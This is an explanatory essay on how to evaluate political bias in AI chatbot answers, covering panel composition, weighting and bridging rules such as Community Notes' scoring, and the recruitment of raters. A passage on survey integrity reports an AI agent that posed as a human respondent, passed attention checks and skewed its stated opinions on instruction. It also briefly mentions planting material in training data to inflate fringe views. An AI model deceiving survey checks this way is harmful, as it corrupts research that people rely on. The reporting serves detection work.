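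Party is still the better division for some prompts. If a user asks which party has managed the economy better, or for a summary of a president's record, the dispute is between the parties. Balancing by party is also easier to explain to the public, and it works when the evaluator has thousands of prompts and no survey question for each. A sensible compromise is to recruit people from across the political range, record their party and ideology, and ask for their position on each issue. The evaluator can then report scores by party and by position, and investigate where the two sets of scores differ.

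### Independents

A panel of only Democrats and Republicans leaves out the largest political group in the United States. In 2025, 45 percent of adults called themselves independents and 27 percent identified with each party, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*. The independents included about 20 percent of adults who leaned Democratic, 15 percent who leaned Republican, and 10 percent who leaned toward neither. Counting leaners as party members, as Pew does, reduces the excluded share from 45 to 10 percent.

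Excluding independents would also make the panel older, because 56 percent of Generation Z adults identify as independents, compared with a third or less of baby boomers. That could distort the findings, since Petrova and colleagues found evidence that age groups differ more than political groups in which models they prefer.

Adding a third block of seats for independents does not work well, because independents do not share a position. Among them, 47 percent call themselves moderate, 27 percent conservative and 24 percent liberal. Balancing by ideology also leaves people out, because a panel of liberals and conservatives excludes the third of Americans who identify as moderates. If the panel is instead balanced by positions on an issue, an independent who opposes school vouchers joins the other opponents.

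People who have no position are harder to classify. The PARETO questions offered two sides and no middle option, so someone undecided about unions had to pick a side. An evaluator could add an "unsure" option and report approval among people who choose it separately, without using their approval to decide which answer is most neutral.

### Countries with many parties

Where several parties compete, left and right may not describe the sides of an issue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Swedish project mentioned earlier, which compared six models with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament. The researchers took the parties' positions from online voter guides, on a scale from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement).

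One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. The Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party agreed completely. The Liberals disagreed, while the Moderates, the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Sweden Democrats disagreed completely. The Social Democrats lead the left bloc and the Sweden Democrats are a nationalist party on the right, yet they took the same position. If voters followed their parties, a panel with equal numbers of voters from all eight parties would have three in favour for every five against. A panel balanced on this issue would need only two sides, each with voters from several parties.

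The researchers also measured how far each model's average position was from each party's. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Being equally far from every party does not show that a model is neutral. The parties' positions were never zero, so a model that always gave a balanced answer would be one or two points from every party on every issue. A model that took strong positions favouring different parties on different issues could have similar average distances. Grok 4.3, for example, scored −0.46 on the third legal gender, while the other models averaged 0.83.

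An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified these texts, and no Swedish readers rated them. The researchers had not yet finished their planned check by human coders. The study therefore shows how the models' texts compared with party positions, but not whether voters on each side would approve of them.

Dividing parties into two blocs can also hide unequal treatment within a bloc. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. The model recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to parties by their views did. It almost never recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, or the BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. Most respondents would still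 have been better matched with a party if they had followed the advice. A panel that counted only left and right could miss how rarely the model recommended Die Linke if it sent those voters to other left-wing parties, and the BSW would be hard to place on either side.

Researchers can map such parties on more than one axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' hypothetical votes on parliamentary motions with parties' actual votes, and places both models and parties on a two-dimensional map. Such a map could help an evaluator see which parties tend to vote together before choosing the sides for a panel.

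Maximum equal approval can work with more than two sides, although it becomes harder to apply. The evaluator could find the lowest score each answer gets from any side, then choose the answer for which that score is highest. But each extra side needs enough raters for a reliable average, and the frontier stage eliminates fewer answers, because an answer survives if even one side likes it best. Stray puts the practical limit at perhaps three to five groups in the earlier essay that proposed the standard.

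### Which positions count as a side

With so few places available, someone must decide which positions are too marginal to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. For example, a chatbot need not present the case for a flat earth whenever someone asks about the planet's shape. But Stray thinks it should engage with that case if the user believes the earth is flat, or if an important policy debate comes to depend on the question.

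Stray and colleagues suggest a numerical rule for deciding which groups get a side. If a population of n people is to have k sides, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views should have a side that represents it. The rule depends on how many people hold a view and not on how plausible their arguments are, which keeps the evaluator from excluding a popular view out of dislike. However, the rule doesn't determine k, and the choice of k can decide whether a view is represented. A view held by 22 percent of the population would be guaranteed a side if there were five sides (a 20 percent threshold) but not if there were four (25 percent).

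The choice of population also matters, because a position that is marginal nationally may be common in one region or among a chatbot's users. Stray also warns that people could try to make a fringe view look popular, for instance by planting material in a model's training data. A survey of a known population is harder to manipulate than a count of opinions online.

Even on a two-sided question, an average can hide the disapproval of a large minority. The abortion question in PARETO grouped people who would ban every abortion with people who would allow exceptions. An answer could satisfy the second group and offend the first but still have a fairly high average approval rating. An evaluator can check for this by reporting approval separately for the strongest and mildest supporters of each position.

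### Whether approval measures fairness

A reader may approve of an answer because it is fair, because it is well written, or because it takes the reader's side. The PARETO results give some support to this objection, since participants considered a one-sided argument for their own view about as fair as an answer that included both views. Asking raters about fairness instead of approval therefore does not make them impartial.

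Stray and colleagues found that ratings of all their statements about fairness, bias, inclusion and approval rose and fell together, and they treat these ratings as measures of one underlying attitude. They see this pattern as a sign that the measure is stable, but it could equally mean that raters do not distinguish what is fair from what they like.

Comparing scores from the two sides provides most of the protection against one-sided answers, because an answer can't meet the standard by pleasing only one side, even if partisans on that side sincerely call it fair. GPT's one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they supported but below 0.50 with the other, and none was the most neutral on any issue.

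The comparison does not help when both sides make the same mistake. If supporters and opponents of a carbon tax all believe an inflated estimate of its cost, they may approve of an answer that repeats it. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch the other's misleading arguments, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research.

A small minority of PARETO participants objected to equal treatment itself as false balance. Participants strongly disliked only 4 percent of two-sided answers, compared with 7 percent of default answers and 14 percent of one-sided ones. An AI model sorted their comments and found the false-balance complaint in 10 percent of the cases where they strongly disliked a two-sided answer. Stray argues that equal approval expresses respect for the people who hold opposing views and does not imply that the views are equally good.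 Someone who thinks one side's position is intolerable can accept that distinction and still reject equal approval as the standard for that issue.

Equal treatment can also favour whichever side already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often a minority, which gains from equal weight, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. The argument about minorities fails when the weaker side is larger, as when low-paid workers outnumber the employers who set their wages. Stray and colleagues accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be justified, but they do not propose a rule for when to do it.

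## Set the panel's size and the rule for combining ratings

After choosing the sides, an evaluator has to decide how many people to recruit from each and how to combine their ratings into a score. Either decision can change which model scores highest.

### How the panel's make-up changes the score

Suppose liberals make up a share p of a panel and conservatives make up the rest. If everyone's rating counts equally, the panel's average is:

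panel average = p × liberal average + (1 − p) × conservative average

Changing p while keeping everything else the same moves the result by:

composition effect = change in p × (liberal average − conservative average)

Given each side's average ratings from Stray and colleagues, raising a panel's liberal share from 50 to 80 percent would lift the score of GPT's liberal answers by 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.47), or about 0.08. GPT's two-sided answers would gain only 0.003, because the two sides liked them almost equally. If both sides give an answer the same average rating, the panel's make-up has no effect on the answer's score.

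The make-up can also change a ranking, as with the default answers of GPT (0.72 with liberals, 0.60 with conservatives) and Claude (0.70 and 0.64):

| Liberal share of the panel | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.660 | 0.670 |
| 67 percent | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 80 percent | 0.696 | 0.688 |

Claude leads GPT by 0.04 among conservatives and GPT leads Claude by 0.02 among liberals, so GPT leads overall when liberals outnumber conservatives by more than two to one. The panel's mix can change which model leads only if each model is ahead with a different side. Claude scored higher than Gemini with both sides, so no mix of liberals and conservatives could put Gemini ahead of Claude.

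The calculated turning point is very uncertain, partly because Stray and colleagues rounded each average to two decimal places. Claude's unrounded lead among conservatives could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.05, and GPT's lead among liberals could be from 0.01 to 0.03. Rounding alone could therefore put the turning point anywhere from 50 to 83 percent. Both leads are also small enough that they may be noise.

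The formula assumes that people rate alone and that any liberals added to the panel rate like the ones already on it. If members discuss the answers first, changing the panel's political mix could also change how each person rates them.

### How many ratings each side needs

A standard formula gives the number of ratings needed to detect a difference between two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

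Here n is the number of ratings in each group, δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their average. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

The table assumes a σ of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale:

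| Difference to detect | Ratings needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.12 (GPT's gap between the two sides) | about 98 |
| 0.06 (Claude's gap between the two sides) | about 390 |
| 0.03 | about 1,570 |
| 0.01 (Claude's lead over GPT on an evenly split panel) | about 14,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of ratings needed. If the assumed spread (σ) were 0.25 instead of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.12 would take 68 ratings a side, and with a σ of 0.35 it would take 133. A small pilot can give a better estimate of σ.

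A panel of about 200 people can show whether liberals and conservatives differ clearly over one model's answers, but it can't rank two models that are almost equally popular. Even with about 3,700 raters for each kind of answer, Stray and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.02 between two models, but not 0.01. An evaluator who can't collect 14,100 ratings per model should report Claude and GPT as tied.

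### Repeated ratings

The formula treats every rating as independent, but two ratings by the same person usually resemble each other. Someone who distrusts AI may mark down every answer. The usual correction is to multiply the number of ratings by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings each person gives and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If each person rates four answers and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so each side needs 157 ratings instead of 98.

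Ratings of the same answer by the same person add even less information. If the seven ratings that each PARETO participant gave an answer had a correlation of 0.7, they would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ratings. The study's 29,736 sets of ratings are therefore a better measure of its size than its 208,152 individual ratings.

The problem is worse when volunteers decide how much to rate. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). About 20 percent of raters supplied about 80 percent of the ratings, and the most active were more politically polarised than the rest. The researchers then ran X's scoring code with some raters removed. The set of notes shown often depended on a few dozen very active raters.

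Suppose, for example, that 100 people give 1,000 ratings, with 20 of them giving 40 each and the other 80 sharing the remaining 200. If each person's own ratings were all identical, the average would be only as precise as one from 31 people who each gave the same number of ratings. An evaluator can prevent this by assigning everyone the same number of answers to rate.

Ratings of the same answer by different people are related too, because they all depend on how well the model handled one prompt. A thousand ratings of one clumsy answer about abortion provide little information about the model beyond that answer. Suppose differences between answers account for 5 percent of the variation in ratings. A model's score on a ten-prompt test would then have a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 0.02, even with unlimited raters. With 200 prompts, it would fall to about 0.005.

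Extra money is therefore often better spent on more prompts than on more raters per answer. Stray and colleagues used 200 prompts, with about 19 people rating each answer, and their statistical model accounted for repeated ratings of the same question and by the same participant. Giving every AI model the same prompts also helps, since an awkward prompt is likely to lower all their scores.

### Weighting an uneven panel

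An evaluator who ends up with 160 supporters of the death penalty and 40 opponents can still give the sides equal weight by averaging each side separately and taking the midpoint. Each opponent then counts four times as much as each supporter. The cost is precision, because half the result rests on only 40 people. If ratings on both sides are equally spread out, the panel is only as precise as an evenly split one of this size:

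effective size = 4 × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With n₁ = 160 and n₂ = 40, the effective size is 128, so weighting reduces precision as much as losing 72 raters would. The loss would be 4 percent of the panel with a 60-40 split and 64 percent with a 90-10 split.

Real samples can be this uneven. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff described the scoring rule for Community Notes, reports a survey wave with 3,487 Democrats and 1,079 Republicans. An average that gave the parties equal weight would be about as precise as one from 3,300 people, even though the two groups total 4,566. The researchers weighted their survey by other traits and trimmed the most extreme weights to limit the loss of precision, but trimming also brings back some of the original imbalance.

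Adding people to the larger side helps only up to a point. Under the assumptions in the table above, a panel with 49 or fewer opponents could not reliably detect a gap of 0.12, however many supporters it had. Weighting also can't correct for a smaller side that is unrepresentative. If most of the 40 opponents are students, weighting gives students' views even more influence. It is better to recruit equal numbers from the start and use weights for small shortfalls.

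### Four ways to combine the ratings

Suppose 40 liberals and 10 conservatives judge whether each of four answers is fair. The evaluator could score their votes in four ways:

- The simple mean is the share of all 50 people who approve.
- Equal weight per side is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates.
- The lower side's score is the approval rate on whichever side likes the answer less.
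- A simple bridging rule pairs every liberal with every conservative and counts the share of pairs in which both approve.

| Answer | Liberals approving | Conservatives approving | Simple mean | Equal weight | Lower side | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 38 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| C | 33 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
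| D | 26 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In these invented votes, a different answer wins under each rule. A wins on the simple mean because every liberal approves of it and liberals fill most of the seats. B wins when the two sides get equal weight, which removes A's advantage but still lets high approval on one side offset low approval on the other. D wins under the lower-side rule because its lower score is the highest of any answer, even though 14 liberals reject it. C wins under the bridging rule because that rule penalises low approval on either side, but less severely than the lower-side rule does.

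The choice of rule also affects scores with real ratings. In the PARETO results, weighting the two sides equally gives Grok's default answers about 0.61, the same as GPT's one-sided conservative answers. Using the lower side's score instead gives Grok's answers 0.56 and the one-sided answers 0.48. An evaluator who wants to avoid answers that one side rejects should therefore prefer the lower-side rule.

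The order of the calculation also affects the lower side's score. Taking the lower of the two sides' overall averages would give Grok 0.60. Stray and colleagues instead took the lower score on each issue and averaged those, which gave 0.56, partly because different sides rated Grok lower on different issues.

Chance also lowers this figure, because the rule uses the lower average even when two equally satisfied sides differ only by luck. If σ is 0.3, the score would drop by almost 0.02 with about 93 raters per side on each issue, and by almost 0.06 with only nine. The lower-side rule therefore needs a reasonably large panel, and comparing models that had different numbers of raters is unfair.

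### How Community Notes works out the sides

Apart from the simple mean, these rules require the evaluator to know which side each rater is on. Community Notes instead estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. People rate notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. As Wojcik and colleagues explain, it then looks for values that make this equation fit the ratings as closely as possible:

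predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u. Someone who approves of nearly everything has a high value.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n after allowing for the raters' leniency and viewpoints. This is the score that decides whether the note appears.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. If they are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they are on opposite sides, it falls.

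The system places raters closer together on the line the more similarly they judge the same notes. It does this without any labels for who is liberal or conservative.

The bridging comes from penalties on large values. The penalty is 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoint values, so the fit uses viewpoint to explain ratings wherever it can. Suppose μ is 0.4 and a note receives only "helpful" ratings, which are 0.6 above μ, from people of average leniency at both +1 and −1 on the line. A shared viewpoint can't explain this agreement, so nearly all of the 0.6 goes to the note's helpfulness score.

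Only raters at +1 have judged the second note. Their viewpoint could explain their approval, and the model penalizes that explanation one-fifth as much as it penalizes helpfulness. If the raters' positions are held fixed, the model attributes five-sixths of the 0.6 to viewpoint, which leaves a helpfulness score of 0.1. The threshold for showing a note is 0.40, so only the first note appears. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84 percent of ratings to be "helpful", would have shown both.

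Notes that score −0.08 or less get the label "not helpful", and those between the thresholds get "needs more ratings". The original system considered only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. After a first calculation, it removed people whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time and people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters, and the system then repeated the calculation. An AI evaluator should not copy the 66 percent filter for questions of value, because the filter could remove people for holding a minority view.

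X publishes the code, notes and ratings, so outsiders can repeat the scoring. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes later additions, including separate models for topics and groups of users, and a limit on how far a note's viewpoint score can be from zero. But every model still places people on a single line, which X's documentation says is "to avoid overfitting".

An evaluator who already knows the raters' positions may gain little from this method. If people on both sides rate every answer and the sides are equally far from zero, i_n ends up close to the midpoint of the two sides' averages, measured from μ, which is nearly the same as weighting the sides equally. The method is more useful when volunteers choose what to rate, or when the evaluator can't ask raters about their politics.

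### Evidence that the bridging rule works

Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging rule by showing notes to Twitter users who were not contributors. Both parties rated its notes more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, including the 84 percent rule, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. People who saw the bridging rule's notes were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced the likelihood of agreement by 22 percent.

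The researchers had used this survey to choose among algorithms, so its results may overstate how well the chosen one works. In a later survey, which had a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction in agreement was about 26 percent. The rule rewards approval from both sides but doesn't make it equal. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats in the later survey found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

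The change of rule may also have affected how people rated. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before Twitter switched rules in February 2022 with the seven months after. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, even though the share of their interactions that was negative rose from 32 to 39 percent. Contributors active in both periods showed the same pattern, so newcomers do not fully explain it. But the platform was changing in other ways too, so the study can't show that the new rule caused the shift.

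Bertani and colleagues also had ten independent evaluators judge 160 notes. Notes written after the switch scored higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that bridging improves quality is therefore weaker than the evidence that it broadens approval.

### What the bridging rule leaves out

The rule leaves most notes unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos examined 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings in data from June 2026 and found that X had published 10.85 percent of them. The rate was much lower on divisive subjects:

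| Topic of the note | Published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2 percent |
| Elections | 7.4 percent |
| Immigration | 6.7 percent |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3 percent |

Readers often see no correction. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme, cites research finding that no note reached "helpful" status on 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has also broadly declined since May 2024. Many of the unpublished notes may have been poor, and others had too few ratings.

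Wojcik and colleagues had warned that the rule might fail to select good notes on contentious subjects. But loosening it could reduce trust in the notes. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from a research organisation that studies disinformation, suggests that people may trust the notes partly because they rarely appear on controversial posts.

An AI evaluation can't leave out controversial answers, since they are usually the reason for the test. If an evaluator reported only the answers that both sides agreed on, a model could look excellent on recipes and scams while its answers on immigration went unreported. A bridging rule should give every answer a score, and the evaluator should report "no agreement" as a finding.

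A single line of viewpoints can also miss important disagreements. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line to the model, it predicted ratings better, but a third line helped little. They interpret the second line as measuring trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They also looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X published 71.5 percent of the notes in this group that divided people least on the second line, and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

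Some of these unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, an answer about vaccines could win equal approval from liberals and conservatives while angering people on both sides who distrust health agencies. Evaluators would see this if they asked raters a question or two about trust in institutions.

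### Fix the rule in advance and publish each side's scores

Different rules can favour different answers, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can also choose the winner. The evaluator should publish the rule before collecting any ratings, including each side's weight, the minimum number of raters, the order of averaging and the smallest difference that will count as a lead. For example, the evaluator might commit to giving each side half the weight, averaging scores within each issue first, and treating models less than 0.03 apart as tied.

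Giving each side equal weight is a reasonable default for the main score, because it is easy to explain and doesn't depend on which side was easier to recruit. The lower of the two sides' scores is a useful second figure, because it shows whether high ratings from one side are masking low ratings from the other. If the two figures rank the models differently, the evaluator should say so.

Whatever rule it uses to combine ratings, the evaluator should publish both sides' averages, with the number of raters and a margin of error for each. A combined score of 0.66 could mean that both sides gave an answer 0.66, or that one gave it 0.92 and the other 0.40. The two averages also let readers apply a different rule or mix of raters. For example, a reader who wants a 40 percent liberal panel can calculate from the published figures that GPT would score about 0.65 and Claude about 0.66.

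## Recruit the raters and collect their judgments

Balancing a panel politically does little good if raters lie about who they are or if the questions push them toward one answer. Pollsters have long dealt with both problems. Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from surveys unrelated to AI, but much of it should apply to AI evaluation because evaluators often hire raters from the same online panels.

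### Where the raters come from

Researchers build a probability-based panel by inviting people chosen at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up on their own, usually to earn money. It is cheaper and faster to use but less accurate. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three panels of each kind and checked the results against known figures for the population. The opt-in samples had about twice as much error (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, 2023).

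Some of the error comes from "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, and errors for those groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Pew Research Center suggests they make these claims to qualify for more surveys, since researchers especially want members of these groups.

The same incentive could affect a balanced panel. If an evaluator advertises for Republicans because the Republican places are filling slowly, some people will falsely say they are Republicans. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using the party people gave when they joined the panel, asking again during the study, and investigating any mismatch.

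Bogus answers can also distort measures of opinion. Good Authority, a politics site, discusses an opt-in poll by YouGov and The Economist that seemed to show widespread antisemitic views among young Americans. When Pew asked a probability-based sample, very few young people denied the Holocaust, and their answers on abortion were less conservative than those in the opt-in poll. An evaluator who sorted opt-in raters by their position on abortion might therefore fill part of one side with people who clicked at random.

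Quotas, which reserve a fixed number of places for each group, do not solve this problem because they control how many conservatives join but not which ones. If a panel has 100 liberals of all ages and 100 mostly retired conservatives, a difference between the sides might come from age. The evaluator should set the same quotas for age, education and region within each side, or match each side to the people it is supposed to represent. In either case, the evaluator should publish the make-up of both sides.

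### How to ask about party

American pollsters usually ask about party in two steps. YouGov, for example, first asks whether people consider themselves Democrats, Republicans, independents or something else. It then asks Democrats and Republicans whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and identifies leaners by asking independents whether they feel closer to either party.

Independents who lean toward a party usually belong with that party's raters. Pew Research Center finds that they overwhelmingly support the party's candidates and tend to share its views. Excluding them would make a panel older and more politically engaged.

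Evaluators should match the two sides on strength of party support as well as number. A panel of 50 strong Democrats and 50 people who only lean Republican has equal numbers, but the Democrats may judge the answers more harshly.

Independents who lean toward neither party are not neutral raters. In a YouGov analysis, 65 percent of them disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 21 percent approved. If an evaluator used them to break ties over an answer about Trump, they would lean heavily against him.

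Every rater should answer the same party question in the same way. Pew Research Center had to adjust its older telephone figures on party before comparing them with online ones, because both the questions and how people answered them differed. An evaluator who recruits Democrats online and Republicans by telephone may be defining party differently for each group.

### Attention checks and artificial respondents

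Researchers have long used attention checks to catch careless raters. A typical check tells people to select "strongly disagree" on a particular line, and anyone who chooses something else probably hasn't read the instruction. AI programs can now pass these checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys on its own while keeping up an invented age, income and party. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks.

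When told to favour one party, the agent still reported its assigned affiliation but changed its opinions. Support for the Republican presidential candidate in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 percent under a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1 percent under a pro-Democratic one. A party quota would not catch this, because the reported affiliations would stay the same. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in major national polls just before the 2024 election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

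These experiments showed what an agent could do, but they didn't measure how many agents were already taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's devices and past behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

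Estimates of the actual number of AI-written responses vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. The study flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the result because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

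University researchers have since produced better evidence. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many real people failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked best and applied them to seven online platforms:

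| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 percent |
| Prolific | 6.0 percent |
| Verasight | 8.6 percent |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 percent |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 percent |
| Clickworker | 14.3 percent |
| Qualtrics | 19.6 percent |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0 percent |

A person who pasted in text could also fail a test, so failing does not prove that a respondent was an AI agent. Most of the platform samples had only 100 to 200 people, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. The table is still a good reason to choose a platform carefully. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

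Fake respondents can distort results more than careless ones. Stray and colleagues found that average approval of Claude's default answers was 0.70 among liberals and 0.64 among conservatives. If a tenth of the raters on each side clicked at random and averaged 0.50, the gap would shrink from 0.06 to about 0.05. If a tenth of the conservative raters were instead agents that always gave the lowest score, the conservative average would fall to 0.58 and the gap would double to 0.12.

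AI agents may also favour AI without being told to. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests rated it much more ethical than those who passed. A panel with many such respondents might rate chatbots too generously.

Real people can also give false answers. The researcher Leib Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad with limited English who took surveys for money (Association for Psychological Science, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*). Such a person could fill a Republican or Democratic place on the panel without holding either party's views.

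Other raters are eligible for the panel but use a chatbot to make their judgments. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This does not prove that they used AI. But if a rater asks ChatGPT whether an answer is biased and submits its response, the evaluator unknowingly records an AI's judgment as a human's.

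Stricter screening can make results less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that matching respondents to voter files increased error because it removed genuine respondents. Voter files list registered voters, so real people who have not registered may not match. Evaluators should report how many raters each check removed from each side, because a check that removes 5 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives changes the panel's political balance.

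A probability-based panel is probably worth the extra cost for an important evaluation. Westwood recommends recruiting by postal address, or using closely vetted panels that people stay on for years. Researchers who use commercial panels should ask how often the company rechecks identities and how many surveys each member takes.

### Hide the model's name and randomise the order

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. Someone who has heard Elon Musk call Grok "anti-woke" may read its answer as conservative because of the name. Hiding the name includes removing any sentence in which the model identifies itself or its maker. Distinctive formatting can also reveal the model, so Stray and colleagues removed it. An evaluator can measure the effect of reputation by showing the names to a random half of the raters and comparing the two halves' ratings.

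The order in which raters see answers can also affect their judgments. A mildly left-leaning answer about gun control may seem neutral after a strongly left-leaning one and biased after a neutral one. Randomizing the order for each rater keeps this effect from always helping the same model, but does not remove it. To see how much order matters, the evaluator can compare the full results with those based only on the first answer each rater judged.

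### Paired comparisons or a scale

Raters can score each answer on a scale or choose between two answers. Choosing is often easier because people use scales differently. One rater may call an answer "slightly left-leaning" while another with the same view calls it "very left-leaning", but both may agree that it leans further left than another answer.

Researchers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have scores a and b for how far left they lean, then:

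probability that a rater picks A as further left = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose raters pick A over B 75 percent of the time and B over C 75 percent of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90 percent, even if no rater compared A with C. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes the framework behind the study by Petrova and colleagues, uses a version of the formula that allows ties and accounts for raters' demographic groups.

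Comparisons alone can't show whether a model is neutral. If every model moved equally far to the left, raters would make the same choices and the scores would not change. An evaluator who wants to call a model left-leaning, and not just further left than its rivals, must also ask raters whether each answer leans left, right or neither way.

### Questions that invite party loyalty

Some raters may answer a question to support their political side rather than to give their real opinion. Chen (2025) criticises rating studies on this ground in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, warning of insincere answers meant "to send a partisan message". Chen does not measure how common such answers are, but a question such as "Is this another example of woke AI?" encourages them because raters can infer from the wording which answer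 their party would like.

A better question is about the text and treats both directions alike. Raters could first say whether the answer leaves out an important argument for the death penalty, then whether it leaves out one against it. They could also write down the missing argument, which is harder to do insincerely than ticking a box. With a pair of answers in the same style, one arguing for each side, the evaluator can check whether raters complain about one-sidedness only when the answer argues against their own side.

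The timing of political questions may matter too. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people stated their position on an issue before reading an answer about it, which could have made them more conscious of their side. If they are asked afterwards, reading the answer might change the position they report. Collecting positions a few days earlier would reduce both problems.

### How Democrats and Republicans rated 24 models

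Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used many of these methods in Model Slant (2025), the study behind the opening death penalty example. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Harrison reports that they also asked participants to suggest more questions for the models and added some to the study. According to the Polarization Research Lab, 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers head to head and made 180,126 judgments of slant, or about 18 per person.

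On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. Some of these slants must have been small, because the overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Republicans and Democrats both ranked xAI, Musk's company, second.

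In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models. Democrats would have had little reason to report left slant in most of the models if raters had simply defended their own party.

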